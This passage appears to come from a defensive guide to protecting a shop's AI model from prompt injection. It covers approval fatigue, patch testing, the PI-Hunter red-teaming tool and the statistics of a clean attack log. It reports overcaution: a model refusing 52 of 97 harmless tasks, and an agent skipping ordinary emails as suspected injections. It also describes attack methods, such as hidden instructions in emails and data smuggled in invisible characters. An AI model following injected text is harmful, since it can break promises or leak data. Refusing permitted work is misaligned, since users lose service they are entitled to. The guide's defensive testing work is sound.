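
### Asking a person first

An assistant can ask for confirmation before it does something irreversible, such as sending money. This works only if people read what they are approving. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its coding assistant approve 97% of permission requests. Most of these requests are probably safe, but people who get used to approving them also approve dangerous ones. According to the website Hyrax, testers stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

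An automatic classifier stopped 89% of the same commands. Anthropic used such results to justify making the classifier the default, but those results don't measure how well it would stop someone who had practised on it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* also discusses running the assistant in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do little damage. A sandbox is safe, but someone has to configure it for each new capability.

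People seem to pay more attention to plans. Hyrax reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of them. This suggests asking for approval rarely and showing the whole action at once, including the recipient and the amount. If the shop's assistant can cancel orders, the customer could confirm each cancellation with a button on the website, because the model can't press it. But even careful users will miss some attacks. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an email can carry stolen data in characters that don't appear on the screen.

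### Testing the new prompt

The developer should now test the patch about half-price coats by running the old and new prompts on the same attacks and the same harmless requests, such as questions about the summer sale or student discounts. The harmless requests are needed because attack success rates alone don't show whether a defense disrupts ordinary use. *The Price of Safety* (2026) cites a detector that mistook ordinary text for attacks, cutting GPT-4o's success on AgentDojo's harmless tasks from 69.0% to 41.5%.

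Developers should also test the old prompt so that they don't blame the patch for existing problems. In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks that contained no attack. The researchers suspect that the model associated the benchmark with attacks, in which case the defence may not have caused the refusals. Running the old prompt twice also shows how much the results vary by chance.

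The developer should next test the patched assistant against an attacker that can revise failed attempts. Before the test, the developer should set the attacker's budget, including how many tries it gets, what it knows, what feedback it receives and which model it uses. The shop might allow 500 tries by the strongest model it can afford and let the attacker see the whole system prompt. A small budget can be misleading, as Deep's 25-round tests showed.

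The developer should also decide in advance what result would stop the release. Two successful attacks in 500 tries may be acceptable when the result is a broken promise about a coat, but not when the assistant can pay invoices.

### Temporary patches as a search tool

An automated attacker often finds one weakness and keeps exploiting it. He, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *PI-Hunter*, use temporary patches to push the search elsewhere. Their tool looks for malicious instructions hidden in the emails, files and websites that an agent reads:

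1. It lists the agent's tools and picks out those that bring in outside text.
2. It writes realistic user requests that lead the agent to fetch and quote that text.
3. A language model checks the agent's steps for signs of a hidden instruction.
4. The tool rewrites its requests in light of what happened.
5. When it finds an instruction, it patches the agent, for example by adding the malicious text to a blocklist in the system prompt or cutting off the source.
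6. It searches again, and the patch prevents it from finding the same thing.

He and colleagues write that the patches "are not intended as permanent defenses". In one test, PI-Hunter found 83% of the compromised sources, while a language model that simply chatted with the agent found 26%. They also measured how evenly the discoveries were spread across different kinds of source:

spread = −(sum of *p* × log *p* over all kinds) / log *N*

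Here *p* is the share of discoveries in one kind and *N* is the number of kinds. The result is 0 if every discovery is of the same kind and 1 if discoveries are evenly spread across the kinds. When both used Gemini 3.1 Pro, PI-Hunter averaged 0.84 and the chatting model averaged 0.11.

It is unclear how much of this the patches achieved. Experiments on PI-Hunter's components found that both the starting requests and the way it rewrote them mattered. The search also found little more after eight to ten rounds, although with Gemini 2.5 Pro it had uncovered only about half of the hidden instructions. Developers therefore can't be sure that a search has found everything when it stops finding anything new.

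The shop could use the same idea for direct attacks. The developer runs an automated attacker against a private copy of the assistant, bans each attack it finds, however narrowly, and lets it keep searching. The developer then deletes all the bans and writes one rule that addresses what the attacks had in common. The narrow bans do no harm because they never reach customers.

### How to read a clean log

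Suppose the shop sees no successful attacks for months. Fernando Irarrázaval's public challenge, in which all 6,000 attempts to extract a secret by email failed, shows how strong that evidence is (Willison 2026, *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*).

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that *n* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest success rate that is still plausible after a clean run:

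*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 3/*n* when *n* is large

If none of 6,000 attempts succeeds, the 95% confidence upper bound on the true success rate is 0.05%. If the true rate were higher, there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing no successes in 6,000 attempts.

But the attempts weren't independent. Irarrázaval (2026) reports in *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* that the first 4,000 emails came from 1,600 senders. One person sent 20 variations in four minutes. The table shows how the limit changes if we count each person, or each approach, as one test. The number of approaches is invented.

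| What counts as one test | Number of tests | Highest plausible success rate |
|---|---|---|
| An email | 6,000 | 0.05% per email |
| A person | 2,000 | 0.15% per person |
| A distinct approach | 20 | 14% per approach |

The same formula applies to held-out families. If the shop holds back four families and none of them works, up to 53% of new families might still work. Lowering that limit to 5% would take 59 families.

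The conditions were also unusual. After a few hundred attacks, the agent began skipping emails as likely injections, and Irarrázaval had to restart it several times. Around the 500th email, the agent wrote in its memory that it was probably dealing with a security exercise. An ordinary inbox contains mostly harmless messages, so an agent reading it would not see such a clear sign of attack. Neither account reports how the agent handled harmless email, and an agent that ignored every message would have had the same perfect record.

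Most of the attacks were single attempts. Irarrázaval wanted the agent to answer every email, but that would have cost too much. He thinks a patient attacker who exchanged 20 messages with the agent would be more dangerous than one who sent 20 variations at once. The 0.05% limit therefore applies only to attackers like those who took part. Willison still advises against using an assistant where an attack could do irreversible damage.

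The shop's own log is weaker evidence than the challenge, because the shop doesn't know how many people have attacked its assistant or whether it has noticed every successful attack.

### Keeping a record and retesting

A useful record lets someone who wasn't there decide whether a rule is still necessary. For the coat, it could look like this:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| What happened | A customer got the assistant to promise a coat at half price |
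| Suspected cause | The model treated the customer's claim about a sale as fact |
| Rule added | Offer only discounts listed in the offers database |
| Tests | The original attack, its variants, and 50 harmless questions about prices |
| Other protection | The order system charges the listed price |
| When to review | At every change of model, and every three months |

The shop should keep the attacks themselves with the record, but not in the prompt, where anyone who extracted it could read them.

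Changing the model can matter more than any patch. In Peters-Gill's tests without CaMeL, the same attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, 24.6% against Gemini 2.5 Pro and never against GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 may have resisted them only because these attacks are out of date. A larger model isn't necessarily safer. Xu and colleagues found that, within two families of open models, the larger versions followed injected commands more often.

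When the shop switches models, the developer can run all the tests with and without each rule. If a rule makes no measurable difference and a failure would do little harm, as with the coat, the developer can delete it to keep the prompt short. If the old attack starts working again, the developer can restore the rule from the record. The scheduled reviews are still worth doing even if the model stays the same, because attackers will be using newer models.
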